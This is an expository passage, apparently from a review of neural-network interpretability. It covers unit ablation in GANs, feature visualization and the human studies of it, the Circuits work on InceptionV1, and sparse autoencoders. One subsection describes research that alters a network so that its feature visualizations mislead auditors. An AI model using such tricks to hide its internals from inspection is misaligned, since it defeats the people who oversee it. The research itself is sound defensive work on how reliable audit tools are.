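Forcing 20 door units to be active added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each building, but did not add doors to trees or the sky. Later layers evidently suppressed the signal where a door would not belong, so a unit's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

Bau and colleagues also used ablation to repair a generator. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units most active in visibly flawed pictures. Removing them reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units raised it to 43.17.

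Image generators provide the clearest cases in which units do what their labels suggest, although the evidence is for groups of units. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees left about half of the tree pixels. In a generator of kitchens, the activation of one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator often made windows without activating that unit.

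### Several units against the best one

Fong and Vedaldi measured how much of a concept a single unit captures, mostly in AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they learned one weight for every unit in a layer and used the weighted units to mark where the concept was in a picture:

M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k])

A_k(x) is the activation of unit k at each position, and T_k is Network Dissection's threshold for the top 0.5% of that unit's activations. The bracket equals 1 where the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ is the function from Hinton's second equation, which gives values between 0 and 1. They compared the combination's mask with the best single unit's mask on new pictures. In a separate classification task, they predicted whether the concept appeared anywhere in the picture. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did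 at least as well as the best unit.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it in the picture | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

High percentages were to be expected, because a combination of units can always match the best single unit by giving the others a weight of zero. It should do worse only when the learning goes wrong. Of the 133 failures in the conv5 detection task, 103 had 20 or fewer positive training examples. The size of the gain is more informative. Combinations scored two to four times as high as single units in networks trained with labels and five to six times as high in networks trained without them, which suggests that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more units.

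Few concepts needed the whole layer, however. Scores for marking a concept's pixels peaked with 8 of conv5's 256 units for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colors. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still used the 16-unit version as a baseline. One conv5 unit used for several concepts responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. For about 82% of concepts in that layer, units with higher IoU scores tended to get larger weights, so single-unit scores are a rough guide to which units belong in the combination.

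Fong and Vedaldi did not ablate anything, so their results do not show whether the classifier uses these combinations.

### Which disagreements are about the networks?

The dispute over single units is largely about which measure to use. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the weak effect on overall accuracy but found large effects on single classes in the same networks. Researchers also use "selective" in different senses. A unit that responded equally to the six animal classes in CIFAR-10 and never to the four vehicle classes would be a perfect animal detector, but its selectivity index would be only (1 − 5/9) / (1 + 5/9) = 0.29. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, reported that "interpretable units" are not critical to generalization, but they used the term for units selective for a class, not units that match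 a concept such as snow.

Freiesleben accepts that class accuracy is the relevant measure but finds the drops, around 8% on average, unconvincing. He expects that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would barely reduce its ability to detect airplanes. The experiments on sets of units make that doubtful, since removing 20 of 512 units was enough to bring accuracy on a class close to chance. They do not settle the question, because Bau and colleagues used a different network and chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy. Freiesleben is more favorable to *GAN Dissection*, which he calls "a strong step in the right direction" because it tests what units do.

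Some differences come from the networks themselves. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks unless they stated otherwise. Without it, the networks had many more highly selective units and lost accuracy faster as units were ablated. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency with their own measure. When they added batch normalization to AlexNet, removing a single unit did less damage to the network's accuracy on any one class. Dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training, reduced this damage much further in the layer where they applied it, but lowered the network's accuracy by 2%.

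Leavitt and Morcos later varied class selectivity directly by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized it. Freiesleben reports that discouraging selectivity could improve performance, and enforcing it made performance worse. A network can therefore do well without many class-selective units, but a trained network can still depend heavily on the interpretable units it has learned, as the VGG classifier did on its units for snow and mountains.

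## What do images generated for a unit show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from existing photographs, which can leave open whether a unit responds to dogs or to the lawns around them. Feature visualization avoids this ambiguity by generating a picture for the unit from random noise, so whatever appears in it should be there because it raises the unit's activation. Such pictures became a standard tool in the late 2010s. Researchers tested only later whether they help people predict what a unit does.

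### The algorithm

Unlike training, feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. Let x be a picture of random noise and a(x) the activation of the chosen unit, which for a channel is usually the average over all positions. The gradient ∂a/∂x gives, for each pixel, how much a small increase in its value would raise the activation. The program moves every pixel a small step in that direction and repeats:

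x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size. Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the same formula. The process stops at a local maximum, a picture that no small change improves, although a very different picture might activate the unit more. The method is hard to apply to text because it requires inputs that can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can.

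Optimizing an image only to activate a unit raises the activation but fills the image with fine, high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert that popularized the method, links these patterns to adversarial examples. The causes are not fully clear, but an important one seems to be that convolutions that skip positions, as well as pooling, leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

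The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnatural pictures:

x* = arg max_x [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

R(x) is large when the picture looks unnatural, and λ sets how much that counts. One common penalty, total variation, measures how much neighboring pixels differ:

R(x) = Σ_i,j [ (x_i+1,j − x_i,j)² + (x_i,j+1 − x_i,j)² ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a noisy picture activates a unit at 50 and has a penalty R of 40, while a smooth picture of a dog's face activates it at 30 and has a penalty of 5. Each picture's score is its activation minus λR. With λ = 0.1, the noisy picture scores higher, 46 to 29.5. With λ = 1, the dog's face scores higher, 25 to 10. With λ = 10, both scores are negative, so a blank gray picture that scores zero ranks above them. The image shown for the same unit therefore depends partly on the λ that the researcher chose.

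### From noise to atlases

Much of the method's history concerns the penalty. Erhan and colleagues used hardly any. In 2015 Nguyen and colleagues studied images, now called fooling images, that a classifier labels with high confidence although a person sees nothing of the kind in them, so a high score does not guarantee a recognizable picture. They also introduced blurring the picture during optimization, which removes fine noise but also weakens real edges. In the same year Mordvintsev and colleagues shifted the picture by a small random amount before each step, so that patterns that work only at an exact position can't build up.

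In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues tried a stronger constraint, searching only among pictures that a trained image generator can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but Olah and colleagues warned that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. They placed all these methods on a spectrum from unconstrained optimization to a search through real photographs. Stronger constraints make the pictures more realistic, but also bring back the misleading correlations that the method was meant to avoid.

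Their own main addition dealt with variety. Optimization normally gives one picture per unit, although a unit may respond to several things. Olah and colleagues therefore generated several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing. For each picture they computed a table G with one entry for every pair of channels i and j in the layer:

G_ij = Σ_x,y A_i(x,y) · A_j(x,y)

A_i(x,y) is the activation of channel i at position (x,y), so G_ij is large when the two channels are active in the same places. The table captures a picture's textures and style while ignoring where things are. The reward is the negative of the similarity between tables, added up over all pairs of pictures a and b:

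C = −Σ_a Σ_b≠a (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

Olah and colleagues generated sets of images for units in GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier, and rewarded differences among the images in each set. For one unit, this produced several kinds of ball. For another, it produced cats, foxes and cars, which makes that unit polysemantic. The reward can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, merely because they make the pictures differ. Olah and colleagues concluded that single units are "not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets."

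*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) moved from single units to the combinations of activations that occur when a network processes real photographs. It collected activations from a layer of GoogLeNet, arranged them on a map with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. It then averaged the activations in each cell and generated a picture for the average. Each cell is labeled with the class that its average activation most supports and sized by the number of activations in it. Carter (2019), announcing the work for Google, called the result "a machine-learned alphabet for images." An atlas gives an overview of a whole layer, which pictures of separate units do not, but each cell is still a generated picture, so the question of how well people understand such pictures still applies.

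### Do the pictures help people?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could use reference images to predict what activates a GoogLeNet channel. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it least. They had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the channel strongly. The reference images were either generated by the method of Olah and colleagues or taken from ImageNet.

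The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with generated pictures and 92% of the time with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a baseline. Guessing would give 50%. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. If they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with generated pictures and in 84% with photographs.

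A second experiment with 23 people gave a wider gap, 72% against 91%, and found no significant difference between lay people and participants who knew the field. Participants did only slightly better on units that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones, which partly answers the suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative. Photographs might have an unfair advantage when the test pictures are also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues argued that the purpose of explaining a unit is to explain how it behaves on natural inputs.

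The main argument for generated pictures is that they separate the cause of an activation from things that merely accompany it, which the task did not directly test. If they do, a person who has seen them should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a gray or colored square over a different part, and were asked to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

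| Reference pictures | Correct answers, crowd workers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Generated | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and generated pictures | 66–67% |

Generated pictures raised accuracy by seven percentage points, as did the other kinds of reference. Always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform region, without looking at any reference, gave 63%. The two researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The squares had a fixed size and shape and could not always cover exactly what mattered, so a finer test might still reveal an advantage for generated pictures. In this test, though, they were no better than photographs on the kind of question where they were supposed to be better.

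### Larger models and harder questions

These results came from one network, and researchers had spent years tuning the method to it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task on nine models, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million pictures. They tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

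With photographs as references, scores were around 80% for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs did worse. Photographs were more helpful than generated pictures in every model tested with both. Generated pictures from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks were much more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less helpful than photographs. The improvement fits the idea that the fine noise and adversarial examples are related.

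Most of these scores come from an easy test, in which the two photographs were from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs from around the 99th percentile instead, scores fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with generated pictures. A person who has looked at a unit's pictures can therefore recognize its most extreme cases but little else. Network Dissection's labels have a similar limit.

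### Networks built to mislead

People may misread an accurate picture, but the picture can also be wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered GoogLeNet so that a unit for feathers still responded to photographs of feathers while its generated picture showed a donut. They added a small circuit containing E, a detector trained to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for the noise-like pictures that occur during feature visualization. If F is the feather unit, D the donut unit and k a large constant, the circuit amounts to

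B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

With k = 100, a photograph of feathers with F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1 gives B = 0 and C = 8, so the new unit A outputs 8. For a photograph of a donut with F = 0, D = 9 and E = 1, A outputs 0. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D, and following the gradient moves the image towards donuts. Replacing every unit in the last layer with a unit like A lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small variation, Geirhos and colleagues made a unit's generated picture show the Mona Lisa.

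A second trick, which needs no detector, relies on the fact that generated pictures usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had almost the same generated picture, and the network's accuracy did not change. Both tricks require altering the network, so they mainly concern outside auditors who receive a model from a company with something to hide.

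Geirhos and colleagues tested pictures generated for the last layer of an unaltered GoogLeNet, where each unit corresponds to one class, so the correct answer is known in advance. In each layer, they measured how similarly the network responds to photographs of a class and to the picture generated for that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A picture generated for the cat unit therefore activates that unit, but in most layers the network's response to it is no more similar to its response to cat photographs than to airplane photographs. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a picture can show a cat in unnatural colors. The low scores in the middle layers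 are harder to explain this way, because those layers respond to textures and parts of objects. The test covered only units in the last layer, so it is weaker evidence about pictures generated for units in earlier layers.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that no better penalty can remove. Suppose a person knows the inputs that activate a unit most and least, and both activations, f_max and f_min. Guessing the midpoint for every other input gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. No way of using the two inputs can guarantee a smaller error, even if the person knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For example, suppose two units each depend on a single brightness value between 0 and 1. One stays near 0 until the brightness reaches 0.9 and then rises steeply to 1, while the other rises almost to 1 by a brightness of 0.1. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, yet at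 medium gray the first is near 0 and the second is near 1. Real units may be more predictable than this worst case, as the above-chance scores of Borowski's participants suggest, but researchers have to test this for each network.

### Revisions in 2026

Later work has also criticized the human studies. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the choice between two photographs but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should have dropped to chance, 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the least activating references.

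The 2023 study ranked the ResNet-50 above the transformer, 83% to 80%. The order reverses when each score is measured against its new baseline, since the ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 26. Comparisons between models are therefore less reliable than they seemed. The advantage of photographs over generated pictures is better supported, because Borowski and colleagues also ran a version with one strongly activating reference and no least activating ones to exploit. Participants still did better with photographs, 73% to about 65%.

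Colin and colleagues then designed tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activations with a few features from a large learned set. Participants saw a generated picture, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in them. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers.

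On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labeled photographs scored 86. Four general-purpose models of the same size, trained on broader data or without labels, scored between 71 and 80. Neither score tracked accuracy on the vision tasks tested, though with six models only a very strong relationship would be detectable. DINOv2, the model whose features people described with the most confidence, had the lowest clicking score. These results support the 2023 conclusion that more capable models are not automatically easier to interpret. They don't show how much the generated pictures contributed, because every participant saw them together with photographs.

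Photographs have a weakness of their own, according to Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Strong activations are rare, so if a researcher collects every photograph above some threshold, many of them will lie just above it, and a slightly different threshold can give a different impression of the unit. They propose sampling pictures from a distribution that weighs how natural a picture is against how strongly it activates the feature:

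q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability of x among natural pictures, s(x) is the activation, β sets the strength of the preference for high activations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one picture is 100 times as common as another but has an activation of 2 instead of 8, then with β = 1 the rarer picture is about four times as likely under q, since e⁶ is about 403. The logarithm of q is βs(x) + log p(x) plus a constant, so the picture that maximizes q also maximizes the earlier objective with −log p(x) as the penalty and λ = 1/β. Sampling from q gives a range of pictures, while maximizing it gives one. In a test on artificial two-dimensional data, with the average activation held at 6, the samples stayed closer to the original data than those from a hard threshold did (a distance of 0.31 against 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1). This distance doesn't show whether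 people predict activations better from such pictures.

### What a generated picture establishes

A generated picture alone proves that a certain pattern can activate a certain unit, and anyone with the network can check this by running the picture through it. This is enough to refute some guesses about what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues described a unit whose first generated picture looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. They then generated a more varied set of pictures, and some had no eyes, so the unit did not need them. The pictures suggested that the unit responds to fur, and photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar color and texture.

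Generated pictures alone cannot show what activates a unit in practice, so photographs are needed too. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) generated pictures for the face region in a model that predicts brain activity. The pictures drove the predicted activity about four times as high as a photograph of a face did, and Bladon and Bent regard them as exaggerated stimuli, not typical examples. Such a picture may exaggerate what the unit responds to, or it may show a pattern that no photograph contains, and the picture alone does not reveal which. Generated pictures can also match the dataset pictures that activate a feature. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, a 2026 study of an image generator, the pictures generated for one sparse autoencoder feature showed a human figure at two of the three stages where the feature was most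 active, and the dataset pictures that activated it also contained human figures. At the third stage the generated pictures were plain.

To show that a unit detects fur, researchers need photographs from the whole range of its activations, including moderate ones, and a count of those that show no fur. To show that fur causes the activation, they need altered photographs, such as the same dog with its fur covered. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated pictures to explore a network, always alongside dataset examples, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They add that someone with access to the network can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most. The 2020 work on units that detect curves used generated pictures as one test among several.

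## Can the connections between units be read as an algorithm?

The study of curves belongs to the Circuits project, a series of essays that a team at OpenAI and its collaborators began publishing in the online journal Distill in March 2020. Most of the work concerns InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Ablation can show that a classifier depends on a unit, but the Circuits team also wanted to know how the network computes the unit. They tried to find out by naming the units in neighboring layers and then reading the weights between them. In the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared this task to reading a program that has variables such as "is_line" and "is_dog" but no definitions for them. He argued that nobody can understand the weights without first understanding the units they connect.

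### Three claims

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the project's opening essay, made three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are their fundamental unit, and that a feature is a direction, often but not always a single unit. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, known as universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

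Olah and colleagues called all three claims "deliberately speculative" and modeled them on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's last claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues were more confident in some of their claims than in others. After thousands of hours of studying units, they believed that the typical unit, or in some cases another direction, is understandable, which goes well beyond what Network Dissection had shown. They described their evidence for universality as "anecdotal".

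### Do the curve detectors detect curves?

The main test case was a family of ten units in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels and prefers a different orientation. The team chose curves because they fall between edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect, and things like ears and faces, which many researchers doubted networks detect. Curves are also easy to draw, and only a few layers separate these units from the pixels.

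Pictures generated for the units always showed curves, even when the researchers optimized the pictures to differ from one another. When they rotated a photograph that activated one unit, that unit's activation gradually fell and the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. They also drew artificial curves, some of which raised a unit's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over ordinary photographs. Color and brightness had little effect, but barely visible changes in a curve's radius or orientation could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The units are therefore less robust than a person's recognition of curves.

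The researchers looked at photographs from the whole range of activations for one unit, number 379, whereas Network Dissection used only the highest activations. The total input to a unit is a sum of products, so they could calculate exactly how much each unit in the layer below had contributed. The contributions came from the curves in the pictures, although many of the photographs that activated the unit most showed clocks, which might suggest a clock detector.

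Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the activations. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, pictures without a curve, and curves facing another way. The strongest activations came reliably from curves. But strong activations are rare, and many pictures that activated the unit weakly contained no curve he could see. Whether this matters depends on how much weight weak activations deserve, so the team multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. If a unit reaches 100 in 1% of cases and 5 in another 10%, the strong cases contribute 1 and the weak ones 0.5, so two thirds of its total activation comes from the strong cases. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of unit 379's activity.

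The researchers attributed the remaining 45% to labeling errors and noisy pictures. They had some evidence for this, since the contributions from the layer below revealed faint curves in many pictures that Cammarata had labeled as having none. But the same small group proposed the hypothesis, labeled the pictures and explained the exceptions, so an independent labeling would have been more convincing. Olah and colleagues claimed only that curves activate these units, that each unit responds most strongly to its own orientation, and that anything else that activates them is rare or has a weaker effect.

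### From lines to curves

A curve detector takes its input from a five-by-five grid of positions in the layer below, so the usual weighted sum runs over positions p as well as units i:

z = Σ_p Σ_i w_i(p) · a_i(p) + b

Here a_i(p) and w_i(p) are the activation and weight of unit i at position p, and b is the bias. For each i, the weights form a five-by-five picture that can be inspected directly. InceptionV1 has a narrow intermediate step between the two layers, so the team multiplied the weights into and out of it together, which ignores the ReLU between them.

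The units in the layer below include detectors for lines and simpler curves. Along the path of the curve, detectors whose orientation matches the curve at that point have positive weights. Detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights. In a simplified example with invented weights, a unit for arches receives input from three positions, at the left, top and right of an arch. It has a weight of 2 for each of a rising line on the left, a flat line at the top and a falling line on the right. It has a weight of −2 for a falling line on the left or a rising line on the right, and a bias of −3.

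| Picture | Total input | Arch unit |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3 | on |
| Pointed roof, with no flat part | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | weakly on |
| Flat line through the top | 2 − 3 = −1 | off |
| Bowl | −2 − 2 − 3 = −7 | off |

The real units behaved much like this. Sharp angles activated them weakly, and the activation grew as the researchers made the corners rounder. Straight lines tended to give a total near zero, and curves facing the other way gave the most negative totals.

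The weights of a curve detector at one orientation are approximately a rotated copy of the weights of a detector at another. Someone who understands one detector therefore understands all ten, and the same is true of the families of line detectors below them. In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes take input from the curve detectors.

### Writing the detectors by hand

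If the explanation of how the network detects curves is right, someone should be able to use it to build curve detectors without copying the network's weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this with a small program that filled in the weights of an empty network, covering hundreds of units over five layers. Edge detectors fed into line detectors, which fed into early curve detectors and then into full ones. The result had about 50,000 weights.

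On artificial curves of varying radius and orientation, the hand-written units approximated the learned ones across the whole range. They handled colors and textures less well than the learned units did, so the explanation accounts for shape detection better than for the learned units' tolerance for varied surfaces.

This shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves. It is much stronger evidence than a persuasive picture, because a wrong account would probably have produced units that did not work. The learned weights may still do other things, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

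### Dog heads and cars

Two circuits in later layers involved less familiar arrangements. In one, which spans four layers, separate groups of units detect dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right. Each group inhibits the other, and a later unit combines them into a detector for heads facing either way. In a simplified form, let l and r be the evidence for each direction:

L = ReLU(l − r)

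R = ReLU(r − l)

head = L + R

With l = 8 and r = 1, the head unit's value is 7. With l = r = 5, it is 0, because the evidence for the two directions cancels out. The network could have used a simpler method, such as adding up fur, eyes and snouts wherever they occurred, and Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had found this one. As a test, the team removed the unit for a right-facing head with a neck. According to Olah, the network then misclassified animals facing right, as the account predicts.

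The other circuit detects cars. A unit in the layer mixed4c has positive weights for windows at the top of its region and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in one unit. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has units.

Three features can share two units without being confused. Suppose unit A is 1 for a poodle, unit B is 1 for a husky, and a car sets both to 1. A later layer can recover the car as ReLU(A + B − 1), which is 1 for the car and 0 for either dog. It can recover the poodle as ReLU(A − B) and the husky as ReLU(B − A). The method fails when a poodle and a husky appear together, because they also set both units to 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, which was also Hinton's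 condition for distributed representations in 1986. A layer with hundreds of units has a very large number of directions that interfere with each other only slightly.

### The unit for cats and cars

The polysemantic unit from *Feature Visualization*, whose generated pictures showed cats, foxes and cars, is unit 55 in the layer mixed4e. The pictures show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the unit does not detect a property that cats and cars share, such as a rounded front with two bright spots.

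Polysemantic units were a serious problem for the Circuits project because its method depends on identifying what the unit at each end of a connection detects. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships, and researchers cannot tell from the weight alone which ones the network uses. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" such a network into one with a unit for each feature, or train networks without polysemantic units, but they had no method for either at the time. The car circuit also suggested that closer inspection would not solve the problem, since the network had a unit for cars and then combined cars with dogs in later units.

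### Objections to the project

Some critics doubted that a few well-chosen examples show much about a whole network. Curves are intuitive, and perhaps people can only understand the parts they could have guessed. The team responded with a family of fifteen units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another essay in the series, nobody would have expected to find them. They probably help detect the edges of objects in front of a blurred background.

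Olah also reported that the team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 units in InceptionV1 "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. This is evidence against the charge that the examples were isolated, although the count rests on the team's own judgment. About 70% of the units, most of them in later layers, were not well understood, and Olah wrote that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network." *ESSI* (2026), a paper on finding concepts in vision models, still describes the readable early layers of InceptionV1 as "the exception, not the norm."

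Another worry was the amount of labor. The researchers expected to understand the ten curve units in a week and spent months on them. Even at a week for every ten units, 10,000 units would take one person about 19 years. They argued that the basics of a family are usually clear within seconds from generated pictures and photographs, and that the months had gone into details. The later studies with human participants, who did much worse on moderate activations than on extreme ones, make this argument less convincing. Automation may do more to reduce the work. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) describes a method that extracts circuits from vision models without manual tracing. These circuits affect the models' output, and editing them can defend a model against adversarial attacks, but someone still has to work out what the units in each circuit detect.

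One reader of the opening essay pointed to the success of very deep residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total and so may adjust the data only slightly. This looks more like gradual refinement than a sequence of steps that people could name. The essay already contained a partial answer, since the team had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in a 50-layer residual network, as well as in AlexNet and VGG, and some low-level features in networks trained on places instead of objects. But these were features of early layers, so later layers might still refine gradually.

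Olah and colleagues cautioned that two units in different networks can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur in one and a dog's body in the other. To establish universality, researchers would have to characterize the features in each network and then show that the same weights connect them. Olah also mentioned an apparent exception in some models trained to play Atari games, which seemed to learn few features that people could interpret.

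A later study, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), did compare connections. It traced a feature for the upper half of a curve in a vision transformer, which has a very different design from InceptionV1 and, like a residual network, keeps a running total of its layers' outputs. Color-contrast features in the first layer combined into a line detector, which fed a curve detector, which fed a more complex one. This order matches the one in InceptionV1. The match is good evidence that curve circuits are universal, and it weakens the argument from residual networks. The evidence does not extend to circuits for dogs or cars.

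Another reader worried that researchers might come to explain 95% of a network's weights while the remaining 5% did something important. A different reader suggested testing this by rebuilding the network from the explained part alone and measuring how much performance it loses. The hand-written curve detectors are a small version of this test, covering well under 1% of the network's weights.

### New curve detectors

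The original curve units did not cover every orientation equally. There were two large gaps, which the team thought other units partly filled by responding to curves at two orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the gaps with sparse autoencoders, which did not yet exist as a standard tool for this work in 2020. In symbols, the method writes activations x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

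x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. A penalty on activity during training keeps the number of active features small. Gorton trained on five billion activations and allowed up to eight times as many features as units.

Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves at orientations that had no dedicated unit. Gorton tested them on artificial curves, as the Circuits team had done, and examined photographs from ten levels of activation instead of only the strongest. The autoencoder also split the polysemantic unit 359, which responds to curves at two very different orientations, mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton raised the penalty on activity, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened,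 which suggests that the double-curve feature was an artifact of imperfect training.

These results show that a network can detect something without having a unit for it, and that reading units one at a time will miss such features. Gorton described the work as a very early report that offered examples rather than a systematic test. The autoencoder for this layer covered only the branch with five-by-five filters, one of several parallel branches in InceptionV1. In a later experiment on the whole layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in that branch, so an autoencoder trained on one branch leaves some features hidden. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of features spread across layers and leaves understanding the whole network to future work.

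### One curve feature instead of many

Gorton's extra detectors raise the question of how many curve detectors there are. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argue that the separate detectors are slices of a single feature. A standard sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction, while theirs gives each feature a block of several directions. The strength of the block shows whether the feature is present, and the position within it shows which variety.

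One block, with room for 16 dimensions, was active for curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues drew artificial curves at each orientation θ and split the block's response m(θ) into waves:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω [ u_ω cos(ωθ) + v_ω sin(ωθ) ]

Here m₀, u_ω and v_ω are fixed vectors, and ω is the number of times a wave repeats in a full turn. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% together. The wave with ω = 1 distinguishes all orientations. The wave with ω = 2 has the same value for a curve and for the same curve turned by 180 degrees. This may explain why some curve units in earlier layers also respond to the upside-down curve, as the Circuits team had noticed. Fel and colleagues think these units depend on the second wave.

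Fel and colleagues found that a few waves account for most of the variation, which is far from what a random baseline gives. This matters because any repeating pattern can be written as a sum of enough waves. The researchers also tested the method on artificial data built from known shapes, where it recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. Some advantage was to be expected, because the data matched the new method's assumptions.

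The ten units still respond to curves, and the hand-written version still works, because a unit that responds to one range of orientations is a good detector for that range. But the claim that features are directions changes, because if orientation is continuous, a method that assigns one direction to each feature has to divide orientation into ranges, and the number of curve detectors it finds depends on how narrow those ranges are.

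## What did single cells in recurrent text networks track?

A recurrent network reads text one step at a time, so it has to store anything it will need later. To predict a closing quotation mark reliably, for example, it must record that a quotation is open. If one memory cell holds that record, a researcher can see it by printing the text and coloring each character by the cell's value. Between 2015 and 2019, several groups found cells that could be read this way, and some tested whether the networks relied on those cells.

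### How a memory cell keeps or drops a value

Most of these networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from 1997. Each memory cell stores one number. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give its update at step t as

c_t = f · c_(t−1) + i · g

h_t = o · tanh(c_t)

Here c_t is the stored value, and g is a proposed new value between −1 and 1. The three gates are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate i sets how much of g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the stored value the rest of the network receives, as h_t. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network recomputes the gates and g at every step from the current input and the previous outputs of all the cells, using the same weights throughout the text.

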